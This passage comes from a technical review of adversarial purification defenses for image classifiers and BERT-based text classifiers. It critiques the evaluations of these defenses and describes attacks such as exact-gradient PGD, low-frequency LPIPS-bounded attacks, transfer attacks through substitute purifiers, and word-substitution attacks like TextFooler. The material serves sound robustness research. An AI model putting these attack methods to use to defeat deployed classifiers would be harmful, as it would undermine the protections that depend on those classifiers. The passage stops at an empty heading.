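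Part of the gain from using 128 draws instead of 10 may come from fewer majority votes going wrong by chance. If 30% of an image's draws are wrong, a vote of ten is wrong about 5% of the time. An attack that checks a new vote after each of 100 steps would almost certainly find at least one wrong vote. With 128 draws, a wrong vote is very unlikely.

Voting time grows more slowly than the number of draws because a graphics card can process many copies at once. On an A100, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one draw, 6.54 for ten and 26.53 for 128. Even with a 128-draw vote, DiffPure's accuracy under attack stayed far below the 70.7% that *ADBM* lists for an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget.

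### Measurements by other groups

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* warns that counting an attack as successful after the first misclassified draw can overstate its strength. It instead saves the attacked images, purifies each one 50 more times with new noise, and averages the classifier's outputs. With this scoring, DiffPure correctly classified 61.57% of images made with DiffAttack's code, compared with the 46.88% originally reported for that attack.

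MEFA used exact gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images and measured 42.75% for DiffPure. This is close to the majority-vote results of Kassis and colleagues, though MEFA used a smaller classifier. On 100 ImageNet images with WideResNet-50-2, it measured 34%, compared with 29.69% by majority vote. This agreement makes the majority-vote scores more credible than the worst-case scores as estimates of what an attacker could achieve against a defender who combines many draws.

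There is less independent evidence on worst-case robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports 14.1% for a diffusion purifier after 100 PGD steps at 8/255. This is similar to DiffPure's figure, but it comes from only 64 images, all of which the system had classified correctly before the attack.

Kassis and colleagues concentrated on ℓ∞ attacks, but MEFA also tested DiffPure at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. DiffPure kept 77.65% accuracy there, so its collapse at 8/255 doesn't extend to every budget. The energy-based purifier that Hill and colleagues built in 2020 had scored 54.9% under BPDA. MEFA, which Hill co-authored, tested a version with a smoother network, which scored 49.8% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients through all 1,500 Langevin steps.

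### What the theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why diffusion purifiers fail. In their account, an adaptive attack targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier, and steers the purifier into generating adversarial images rather than returning inputs to the natural data.

Let M(u) be the probability that the classifier gives image u its correct label. The attacker wants to lower the average of M(g(x)) over the purifier's random draws, and the gradient of that average is

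∇ₓ E[M(g(x))] = E[Jᵀ · ∇M(g(x))]

Here J contains the derivatives of one draw's purified image with respect to the input, and ∇M is the classifier's gradient at that image. The equation applies the chain rule to each draw and averages the results. An attacker can therefore find useful changes to x by averaging gradients over draws, and those changes work by altering the images the purifier produces.

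The proof writes the same average as a sum over all possible denoising paths. In that form, x affects only the probability of each path, while the classifier's output for a given purified image is fixed. The attack still uses both networks, although Kassis and colleagues interpret this form to mean that it acts on the diffusion model alone. The two forms are equal, and the first contains the classifier's gradient as a factor. If the classifier gave every image the same probabilities, ∇M would be zero and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

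The theorem also describes the diffusion model's weights as changing with x, but in an actual attack the weights stay fixed and only the images passing through the network change. The same argument would apply to any smooth preprocessing step, even a blur.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't establish how far an attacker can move the purified image within the budget. A purifier that shrank every allowed change almost to nothing would satisfy the theorem and still be robust. The proof also doesn't rely on any error in the learned score, so it cannot show that the purified images are unnatural. Only the experiments show that an attacker can move the image enough to change the label. For DiffPure at 8/255, the attack changed the label for roughly half the images under a 128-draw vote.

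*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* separately reports that purification seldom restores the classifier's original response. More often, it weakens the perturbation by smoothing it into a consistent direction. This finding is consistent with the idea that attackers can steer a purifier, but it doesn't show that errors in the diffusion model are the cause.

Kassis and colleagues also argue from the theorem that if accurate gradients already steer the purifier, the additions in DiffAttack and DiffHammer are unnecessary and may do harm. The chain rule doesn't imply this, because a different loss or a different weighting of draws can still lead to a better perturbation. They tested the claim by running all three attacks with corrected gradients.

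| Attack with corrected gradients, CIFAR-10 | DiffPure: worst case | DiffPure: majority vote | GDMP: worst case | GDMP: majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under majority vote, the additions gave no clear benefit, and DiffHammer did noticeably worse against GDMP. DiffAttack also did worse on ImageNet, where DiffPure with DeiT-S kept 42.21% accuracy, compared with 32.81% under plain AutoAttack. This supports using the simpler attack against a voting defense. In the worst case, where a single wrong draw is sufficient, DiffHammer fooled DiffPure on 18 more of the 256 images than AutoAttack did. Kassis and colleagues dismiss such differences as random variation, but this one is large enough to suggest that DiffHammer has an advantage in that setting.

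### The low-frequency attack

With majority voting, DiffPure kept some robustness to pixel-budget attacks. Kassis and colleagues suspected that these attacks fail on many draws because they create sharp differences between neighboring pixels, which the purifier's noise easily covers. They therefore adapted an attack designed to remove watermarks from images. It applies a separate smoothing filter to each pixel, so that neighboring pixels change together, and adjusts the filters to make the purified images fool the classifier.

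Smooth changes probably survive because a diffusion purifier mostly keeps changes to features that vary a lot across natural images, such as broad shading and color. The purifier has to keep these features because they carry much of an image's real content.

The attack limits the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images, not the change to each pixel. LPIPS measures how differently a trained vision network responds to two images. Kassis and colleagues allowed a distance of at most 0.05. They used a majority vote over 128 draws on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

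| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure under attack | GDMP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 0.00% | 0.39% |

Clean accuracy with voting was between 72% and 93%. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 did no better under the attack, at 0.78%, so the attack doesn't work only on purifiers in front of ordinary classifiers.

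These scores don't belong in the same ranking as those measured at 8/255. A pixel budget limits every pixel equally, however harmless a change looks, while an LPIPS limit can let some pixels change much more. With WideResNet-70-16 and 128 votes, DiffPure's score fell from 47.72% under the pixel-budget attack to 3.13% under the smooth one. The drop could be due to smoother changes, larger changes, or both. Running the smooth attack within the 8/255 budget would help distinguish these explanations.

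It is also uncertain how well the limit preserves an image's meaning. Kassis and colleagues took 0.05 from earlier work and showed sample images, but they didn't ask people to label the results. A neural network computes LPIPS, so a small distance is good but indirect evidence that a person would still see the same object.

The attack is still a fair test of the claim that purifiers need no assumptions about how an attacker will change the image. Nie and colleagues made that claim for DiffPure and supported it by testing against StAdv, which doesn't follow a pixel budget either. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv could also defeat all the purified systems, but it visibly damaged the ImageNet images. If people don't notice a change to an image, a defender worried about real misuse has little reason to care whether it stays within 8/255.

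Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, report that diffusion purification works against low- to high-frequency distortions. This would contradict the DiffBreak results only if their attacks were also optimized through the purifier. Low frequency alone may not be enough to defeat purification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests each web page with both a pixel-space perturbation and a low-frequency one, and scores the defense on the worst result.

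Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, reproduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10, using 64 images and three trials. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0%. They also tested two purifiers that repeatedly adjust the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model, combined with a second model trained to recognize adversarial perturbations. These scored 85.41% and 90.10%.

If those figures are accurate, the low-frequency attack defeats the usual noising and denoising procedure but not every purifier built on a diffusion model. The results call for caution because the designers tested their own purifiers, and attacks on both must differentiate through another optimization loop. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that mishandling this loop can severely inflate robustness. One of their simpler purifiers scored 88.27% under PGD with a one-step gradient approximation but 71.09% under AutoAttack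 with gradients computed through the full procedure.

### MimicDiffusion

Missing guidance gradients matter most for a purifier that uses the input only as guidance, such as *MimicDiffusion* (Song and Lai, 2023). *MimicDiffusion* generates a new image from pure noise instead of adding noise to the attacked image, and pulls the new image toward the input during the middle part of the process.

They measure the difference between the two images by the sum of absolute pixel differences. The gradient of this distance depends only on whether each generated pixel is brighter or darker than the input's. Suppose a pixel is 0.20 in the clean image, 0.23 in the attacked one, and 0.50 in the image being generated. The guidance then lowers the generated pixel by the same amount whether it uses the clean or the attacked image. As long as every generated pixel differs from the clean one by more than the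 perturbation budget, the perturbation has no effect on the guidance.

That condition fails as the generated image approaches the input, so Song and Lai add a second guidance term that compares enlarged copies of the two images. They enlarge the images with bicubic interpolation, which is linear, although they describe it as a non-linear operation that increases the distance between the images. Because it is linear, it acts on the perturbation in the same way as on any other difference.

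MimicDiffusion reportedly kept 92.67% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with about 71% for DiffPure. MimicDiffusion's clean accuracy was 93.32%, so the attack had almost no effect. A gap this small is a reason to check for masked gradients. In the published formula, the input affects the result only through the signs of pixel differences. A sign is constant except where it flips, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as with rounding. The 92.00% that Song and Lai reported under BPDA with EOT is also weak evidence of robustness.

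Kassis and colleagues say the score was high because the software didn't keep the second derivatives of the guidance, which left the attack without meaningful gradients. Whichever problem mattered more, their corrected attack found a useful direction. With 128 draws, MimicDiffusion's worst-case robustness was 2.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and 4.3% with WideResNet-70-16.

The majority-vote scores were 25.78% and 27.73%. Voting normally helps the defender, so the fall from 92.67% to 25.78% is due to the better attack rather than stricter scoring. With WideResNet-70-16 and the same number of votes, the older purifiers GDMP and DiffPure scored 32.81% and 47.72%, both higher than MimicDiffusion.

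## 2025 to 2026: newer image purifiers and attacks that transfer between them

By 2025, researchers knew that a proper test of a diffusion purifier must use exact gradients, take enough random draws and attack steps, and purify each attacked image repeatedly. Designers of newer purifiers met some of these conditions in their tests, but rarely all. Under the more careful attacks, their purifiers scored below adversarially trained classifiers at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* showed that images made to fool one public diffusion purifier usually fooled other purifiers too.

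### Noise fitted to the image

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every pixel of every image. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, describe two purifiers from 2025 that vary the amount. SSNI, short for Sample-Specific Noise Injection, adapts the noise to each image, and Divide-and-Conquer mixes different strengths of noise. (Both appear again below, in tests on web pages.)

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares SSNI and Divide-and-Conquer with DiffPure on 500 photographs that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly without a purifier. On unattacked photographs, accuracy was 97.8% with SSNI, 95.6% with Divide-and-Conquer and 95.2% with DiffPure. The order reversed under an attack that was built on a different diffusion purifier and had a perturbation budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 8.8% with SSNI, 30.4% with Divide-and-Conquer and 36.4% with DiffPure.

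SSNI may do badly because it changes these images less. BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function, works best when the purifier changes the image little. It fooled the system on 64.0% of images with SSNI, compared with 15.8% with DiffPure. An attacker may also be able to influence how much noise SSNI adds, since that depends on the image, but the test didn't measure this.

### Noise fitted to frequency

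Huang and colleagues observed that common attacks put most of the perturbation into high frequencies, the fine detail of an image. Their purifier, MANI-Pure, is meant to concentrate the noise there and spare the broad shapes:

1. Split the attacked image into eight frequency bands with a Fourier transform, and compute the average magnitude M of each band.
2. Give each band a weight of about 1/M^γ, with γ between 1 and 2, so that weak bands count more. These are usually the high frequencies.
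3. Transform the weights back into a map with one value per pixel, and multiply the noise at each pixel by that value.
4. During denoising, keep the low frequencies close to those of the attacked image.

The third step doesn't have the intended effect. If the noise at each pixel is independent, its expected energy is the same at every frequency, even when its strength varies across the image. The published formula therefore changes where the noise falls in the image but not how its expected energy is spread across frequencies.

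Most of the benefit came from the fourth step, an earlier method called FreqPure. On its own, FreqPure raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, while the noise map alone raised it by 0.8 points, or four of the 512 test images. But FreqPure also preserves low-frequency perturbations, which the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues produces. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

They used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, as the classifier, and reported 94.1% clean accuracy and 91.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with ten steps and ten draws per gradient. They don't explain how they computed gradients through the purifier.

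Other results in the paper suggest that this attack was weak. It left DiffPure at 85.6%, one point below its clean accuracy, although better attacks had already reduced DiffPure to about 46% with other classifiers. When Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with WideResNet-28-10, MANI-Pure's score fell to 61.3%. CLIP alone scored only 2.2% under the same attack, so its own robustness can hardly explain the 30-point drop.

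A more basic problem with their ℓ2 test was that the PGD attack was too weak. At a budget of 0.5, PGD left the undefended CLIP classifier with 55.9% accuracy, while AutoAttack left it with 0%. The stated step size was 0.007, so ten steps could change an input by at most 0.07.

Huang and colleagues justified using ten attack steps by showing that more steps hardly changed the purifiers' scores. But an attack also stops improving when its gradients are uninformative, so this result alone doesn't show that ten steps were enough.

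### Heavy noise and a pull toward the input

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, used far more noise and tried to limit the damage to the image. On CIFAR-10, NADD starts with noise of standard deviation 16, compared with about 0.34 for DiffPure, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. That is enough to hide the image almost completely. To recover it, NADD mixes each denoising step with a target close to the input:

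next image = (1 − w) · (result of the denoising step) + w · (x + u)

Here x is the input, which may have been attacked, and u is a random vector with a length between 0.75 and 1. The vector is meant to keep the result close to the input but not identical to it. The mixing stops when the noise level falls to 0.585, and the diffusion model finishes without it.

The published settings suggest that the heavy noise does less than the design implies. The weight w stays above 0.85 throughout the mixing, so each step replaces at least 85% of the working image with the target, and less than 0.4% of the initial noise is left after three steps. The target contains the whole perturbation, and u is too small to cover it, since a full 8/255 perturbation has a length of about 3.5 on this scale. So most of the cleaning probably happens after the mixing stops, when the network removes detail as if the image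 still carried noise of 0.585.

The paper's tests fit this reading. When the mixing continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping it earlier raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, much as a higher t* does in DiffPure. Increasing the initial noise up to 16 also helped, which the formula doesn't readily explain.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a stronger attack than Huang and colleagues. NADD takes fewer than 38 denoising steps, so they could compute gradients through all of them. They measured 59.5% robust accuracy and 90.2% clean accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per gradient. Lee and Kim had measured 46.84% robust accuracy for DiffPure with the same number of PGD steps and draws but approximate gradients.

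The paper did not test repeated purification of the same image, and it left attacks tailored to NADD for future work. Extra noise during denoising raised the ℓ∞ score, so part of the 59.5% may depend on the attacker not knowing the noise.

The claimed record on ImageNet is less convincing. NADD scored 44.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and Nguyen and colleagues compared this with the 42.15% that Lee and Kim had measured for their purifier under PGD. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored almost 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a two-point lead across different attacks is weak evidence that NADD is more robust.

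NADD is faster than earlier purifiers, taking 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card. That is about four times as fast as DiffPure, which took 4.13 seconds on the same card. The advertised 47-fold speedup is relative to Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier.

MANI-Pure, NADD, and *DBLP* all feed parts of the attacked image back into the denoising process. *DBLP* does this by guiding denoising with edge maps drawn from the image. This preserves detail but also gives the attacker direct influence on later steps. GDMP's guidance had the same weakness.

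### Compression and realism

*Keep It Real* (August 2025) examines purifiers that replace the diffusion model with an image compressor. The compressor encodes the image in a shorter form and rebuilds it, which should discard small perturbations. Training a learned compressor minimizes

size + λ · distortion − β · realism

Distortion measures how far a rebuilt image is from its original, and realism measures how closely the rebuilt images, taken together, resemble natural ones. Where leaf texture was lost, the compressor generates a plausible replacement if β is high and leaves a blur if β is low.

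The main experiment used CRDR, a compressor with adjustable realism, in front of a ResNet-50. The attack was PGD with exact gradients on 5,000 ImageNet images.

| CRDR setting | Clean accuracy | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| High realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Higher realism also improved clean accuracy, which explains part of its advantage. But after 400 steps at 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

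According to the paper, realistic reconstructions are hard to attack because they contain fewer of the artifacts that confuse a classifier and because the invented detail can cover what is left of the perturbation. The alternative explanation is masked gradients, which clearly protected one older compressor, Hyperprior. It scored 78.9% after 400 PGD steps, and replacing its gradients with random numbers barely changed the score. A BPDA attack that used a U-net trained to imitate Hyperprior as its stand-in reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

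Against high-realism CRDR, by contrast, exact gradients made the ten-step attack stronger, leaving accuracy at 35.9%, compared with 47.6% for the U-net stand-in. The classifier's loss varied no more sharply around attacked images with high realism than with low realism, though at both settings it varied about six times as much as without a compressor. Realism therefore doesn't seem to add gradient masking, but CRDR may cause some at either setting.

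These compressors are deterministic, so an attacker doesn't need EOT and gains nothing by resubmitting an image. The score at 4/255 fell by only 0.7 points between 200 and 400 steps, which suggests this attack was near its limit. CRDR is also fast: it processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, while Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour. The main drawback is clean accuracy, which was about 81% without compression.

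### Comparison with adversarial training

The table lists the attack used for each score and also includes adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench. Huang and colleagues measured the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, DIAT and MeanSparse. *Keep It Real* selected the ImageNet models from the top of the leaderboard in 2025.

| Defense | Clean | Robust | Attack | Gradients | Draws per gradient | Tested over repeated draws? |
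|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | | | | |
| MANI-Pure, CLIP | 94.1% | 91.0% | PGD, 10 steps | Not stated | 10 | No |
| MANI-Pure, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.6% | 61.3% | PGD, 10 steps | Not stated | 10 | No |
| NADD, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.2% | 59.5% | PGD, 200 steps | Exact | 20 | No |
| Adversarial training, DIAT | 92.7% | 70.5% | AutoAttack | Exact | Not random | Not needed |
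| Adversarial training, MeanSparse | 93.0% | 68.9% | AutoAttack | Exact | Not random | Not needed |
| **ImageNet, 4/255** | | | | | | |
| NADD, ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 44.2% | AutoAttack | Exact | 20 | No |
| High-realism CRDR, ResNet-50 | 62.0% | 19.2% | PGD, 400 steps | Exact | Not random | Not needed |
| Eleven RobustBench models | 75.9–81.5% | 58.0–70.7% | PGD, 10 steps | Exact | Not random | Not needed |

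CRDR was tested more thoroughly than the other new purifiers and had the lowest score. NADD's CIFAR-10 result is the best supported among the diffusion purifiers, and it is about ten points below the results of the adversarially trained classifiers. MANI-Pure claimed the top robust accuracy on RobustBench, but that claim depends on the CLIP result.

On ImageNet, NADD beat the adversarially trained models that its designers chose for comparison, which date from 2019 to 2021. The newer models in the table scored at least 13.8 points higher than NADD. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because ten-step PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, and the newer models use more modern networks than a ResNet-50. Putting CRDR in front of these eleven models didn't help any of them, and at 4/255 each lost between 3.9 and 6.0 points.

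Purification is more competitive under ℓ2 attacks. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, NADD scored 81.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.0% for DIAT and 86.0% for MeanSparse.

### One attack on eight purifiers

All of these scores assume that the attacker has access to the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* considers an attacker who has never seen the purifier and cannot send it test images. This attacker instead has full access to a substitute, a public diffusion purifier shortened to three denoising steps. The attacker also knows the classifier, which is the same ResNet-50 throughout.

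The attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD for 40 steps and computes each gradient through the substitute and the classifier, using five draws. It takes 2.3 minutes per image. The experimenters then passed the attacked images, unchanged, through eight other purifiers. They used a budget of 4/255 because large perturbations can confuse a classifier simply by damaging the image. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on every image against every purifier.

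| Purifier | Correct without attack | Fooled by PGD on the classifier alone | Fooled by PGDTransfer, diffusion substitute | Fooled by PGDTransfer, mean-filter substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100% (same purifier) |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 89.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| JPEG | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
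| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 95.6% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

The paper's reported average success rate of 80.4% includes attacks on the classifier without a purifier, which succeeded 87.6% of the time. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. Some of these successes are ordinary classification errors, since the system also misclassified 2% to 13% of unattacked images, depending on the purifier.

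Ordinary mistakes and image damage can't explain most of the result. In another test, the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, which is unlikely to happen by accident. With a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 66.0% of images against DiffPure and 96.6% against SSNI.

The result for DiffPure is the least surprising because the substitute adds the same amount of noise and removes it in fewer steps, which makes the attack close to Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. The attack's success against JPEG, which contains no diffusion model, is stronger evidence of a shared weakness. More specialized attacks did no better with the same substitute. With the undefended classifier included in the average, DiffAttack scored 76.8% and DiffHammer 64.5%.

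### What the sensitivity maps measure

To explain why the attack transfers, the paper maps where each purifier lets changes through. For each image, the experimenters average ten purified versions as a baseline. They then add five random patterns to the image, one at a time, each of which moves every pixel value up or down by 16/255. They average ten purified versions for each pattern and compare them with the baseline. Every pixel value gets one of three labels:

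- Purified (0): no pattern changes the output by more than 2/255.
- Smooth (−1): every pattern changes the output by more than 2/255 in the same direction, although the patterns moved the input in both directions.
- Sensitive (+1): any other response.

The maps contained many smooth locations and fewer purified ones. The paper concludes that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often weaken or redirect it. The cosine similarity between different purifiers' maps was positive for every pair, which the paper takes as evidence that the purifiers share sensitive regions.

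Both conclusions are plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for them. All five comparisons use the same baseline, so if chance makes the baseline unusually low at some pixel, all five responses there will be positive. If a purifier ignored the patterns and its output varied only at random, the baseline would be the highest or lowest of the six averages a third of the time. About 31% of pixel values would meet the same-direction condition before the 2/255 threshold removed the smaller differences.

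The similarity measure has a related problem. If two maps each mark 80% of locations as sensitive and the rest as purified, their cosine similarity is 0.8 even when the sensitive locations in one are unrelated to those in the other. A positive score may mean only that both purifiers have many sensitive locations. The transfer rates are much better evidence of a shared weakness because they measure it directly.

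### Secret purifiers and random switching

These results weaken the case for keeping a purifier secret. An attacker can replace the defender's model with a good enough substitute, which public diffusion models can provide. The choice of substitute matters, since attack images made through a mean filter fooled the system with DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. But images made through the diffusion purifier also worked well against the simple filters, so an attacker who doesn't know the defense can start with the diffusion purifier.

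The paper also argues that switching among purifiers at random would fail, but it doesn't test this. Based on the published rates, a defender who picked one of the eight purifiers with equal probability would be fooled 79.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for one who always used ContrastDiff. MagNet's random choice among eight autoencoders had a similar weakness in 2017, because one image could fool many of them at once. A vote across different purifiers might still help if they fail on different images, but the average rates don't show whether they do.

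Keeping the classifier secret may offer more protection. The experiment used the same ResNet-50 behind every purifier to isolate the purifier's effect. The mean-filter substitute failed, which shows that sharing a classifier isn't enough for an attack to transfer, but sharing one may still be necessary. In a separate test without purifiers, PGD images made for the ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled three other standard classifiers only 1.4% to 3.6% of the time. Images made through a purifier might transfer better. Testing PGDTransfer against a different purifier and classifier together would show how much a defender gains by keeping both secret.

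## 2022 to 2026: purifying text before a classifier reads it

Text purifiers appeared in 2022, about five years after the first purifiers for images. They rewrite a text, or a classifier's internal representation of it, before the classifier assigns a label. In published tests, the best kept accuracy above 80% under attacks that cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 20%. But nearly all of those attacks were designed for classifiers without a purifier, and nobody has re-tested text purifiers as thoroughly as several groups re-tested DiffPure.

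### How attackers change a text

The sentence "it's a charming and often affecting journey" comes from SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences that people labeled positive or negative. An attacker wants a classifier to label it negative while a person would still label it positive.

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255, which is invisible. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, point out that inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attackers therefore replace the single numerical budget used for images with several rough limits, such as the share of words changed, the number of new grammar errors, and a similarity score from a network that compares whole sentences.

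TextFooler and similar attacks need only the classifier's output probabilities. They delete or mask each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the prediction, probably "charming" in this sentence, then try replacements for those words until the label changes.

TextFooler replaces words with synonyms from a list, so "charming" might become "lovely". BERT-Attack takes its replacements from BERT, which can suggest words that fit a gap in a sentence. DeepWordBug changes characters and might turn "charming" into "charmnig".

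The number of candidate replacements an attack can try for each word greatly affects the classifier's accuracy. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) measured 94.1% accuracy for a BERT classifier on clean IMDB movie reviews. The TextFooler attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 20.4% with 12 candidates per word and to 2.8% with 50.

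These attacks query the classifier at every step. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that TextFooler needed an average of 348 queries to fool an undefended BERT on a short news item, and 540 on a movie review. A random purifier makes the classifier's probabilities fluctuate, so the attacker may pick the wrong words. But it also gives the attacker hundreds of chances to get a wrong answer by luck, and a single wrong answer counts as a success.

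### Mask and refill

Li and colleagues describe their purifier as the first for text. It does the following:

1. Make ten copies of the text, hide random words in each, and insert some extra blanks.
2. Let BERT fill in the blanks.
3. Classify all ten copies and average the probabilities.

The blanks correspond to DiffPure's noise, and BERT to its denoiser. If the attacked word in the example is hidden, BERT receives "it's a ___ and often affecting journey". It might fill in "beautiful", which keeps the sentence positive, or "difficult", which may not, so a single copy is unreliable. In the main version, one BERT both fills the blanks and classifies the text, and its training includes adversarial changes to the numerical vectors that represent words.

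The attacks ran against the whole pipeline, so every query passed through the purifier. Under TextFooler with 50 candidates per word, accuracy on IMDB reviews was 51.0% with the purifier and 2.8% without it. On AG News, a dataset of short news items in four topics, the purifier raised accuracy only from 19.4% to 34.9%. Under BERT-Attack with 48 candidates, accuracy on AG News was 22.5% with the purifier. The news items average 40 words and the reviews 220, so BERT has less context for repairing the news. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean text by little more than one point on both datasets.

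In a smaller test with 100 reviews and 12 candidates, accuracy under attack was 72% with ten copies, 20% with one copy and 10% with no purifier. Ten copies may do better than one because they clean the text better, or because averaging removes many random errors. With one copy, the system misclassified 13% of reviews even without an attack, so an attacker making hundreds of queries would often hit one of these errors by chance.

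Using more than ten copies brought no further gain. Li and colleagues suspect that averaging over more copies smooths the scores, which lets the attack detect small differences between candidate words. If they are right, part of the protection comes from confusing the attacker rather than from repairing the text.

### MaskPure and the hidden votes

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) hides 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input. One BERT, fine-tuned on the same kind of text, fills the blanks, and a separate, ordinary BERT with no adversarial training classifies the text. Gietz and Kalita compared three ways of reporting the result and ran new attacks against the complete system for each.

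| What the system returns, AG News | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 12 candidates | TextFooler, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 37.1% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| Average of the 11 sets of probabilities | 68.9% | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| Share of the 11 votes for each label | 79.2% | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Winning label only | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 96%. On 100 IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler using 50 candidates, returning only the winning label raised accuracy from 0.9% to 64%.

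The last two rows of the table describe the same purifier. Given the same 11 copies, both versions choose the same label, so the 15-point gap under the strongest attack comes from what the attacker can see. When the system returns only the winning label, deleting "charming" usually leaves the output unchanged, so TextFooler cannot rank the words. This hinders an outsider, but an attacker who runs a private copy of MaskPure can read the votes. Gietz and Kalita themselves call for attacks that can cope with majority votes.

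Any one replaced word stays visible in about 70% of the copies, and the chance that most of the 11 copies hide it is about 8%, so the vote probably doesn't work mainly by deleting the attacker's words. Refilling the words around a replaced word may still change how the classifier reads it, and when an attacker replaces many words, most copies lose a few of them.

MaskPure also comes with a certificate, adapted from earlier work on random masking. Let p be the probability that a randomly masked and refilled copy gets the right label, and Δ the share of copies in which at least one altered word stays visible. The vote is then safe, approximately, if

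p · (1 − Δ) > ½

Gietz and Kalita report that the typical news item is certified against one changed word at 30% masking and two at 60%, but their formula doesn't support either result. At 30% masking, Δ is 0.7 for a single changed word, so the formula's left side cannot exceed 0.3. At 60% masking, the formula can certify against one changed word but not two.

### DiffuseDef denoises inside the classifier

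DiffuseDef cleans BERT's hidden state for a text rather than the text itself. The hidden state is a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Unlike words, these vectors can have Gaussian noise added to them, so a diffusion model can clean them. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained one extra network layer to predict noise added to the hidden states of clean texts, and placed it just before the final classification step. The system makes ten slightly noisy copies of the hidden state, runs five denoising steps on each, and classifies the average. In the example, "charmnig" would stay in the sentence, and only BERT's representation of it would change.

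The ten copies pass through only the small extra layer, so the defense needs about six times the computation of BERT alone, compared with ten times for methods that rerun the whole classifier.

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a third query attack, TextBugger, ran against the complete system on 1,000 texts per dataset. The best version starts from a classifier already adversarially trained with FreeLB++. Under TextFooler, adding DiffuseDef raised that classifier's accuracy from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 66.7%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

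Denoising reduced the average distance between the hidden states of attacked and clean texts by 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66, which seems small next to the 30-point gain in accuracy. Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that with DiffuseDef, single words less often had a large effect on the output, which makes it harder for an attacker to rank words by importance.

Two white-box attacks lowered DiffuseDef's accuracy further. On IMDB, it fell to 50.3% under T-PGD, a version of PGD for text, and to 28.2% under SemAttack, which optimizes changes to the word vectors. The undefended BERT scored 3.0% and 1.3%, so DiffuseDef still helped, but its 82% under TextFooler is weak evidence of how well it resists an attacker who has the model's weights.

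Another classifier in the same tests, RSMI, combines random smoothing with masking. On AG News, its accuracy was 79.6% under T-PGD, a white-box attack, but only 52.6% under TextFooler, a black-box attack. The two attacks work under different limits, but Athalye and colleagues in 2018 listed white-box attacks doing less damage than black-box attacks as one of the warning signs of masked gradients.

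### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

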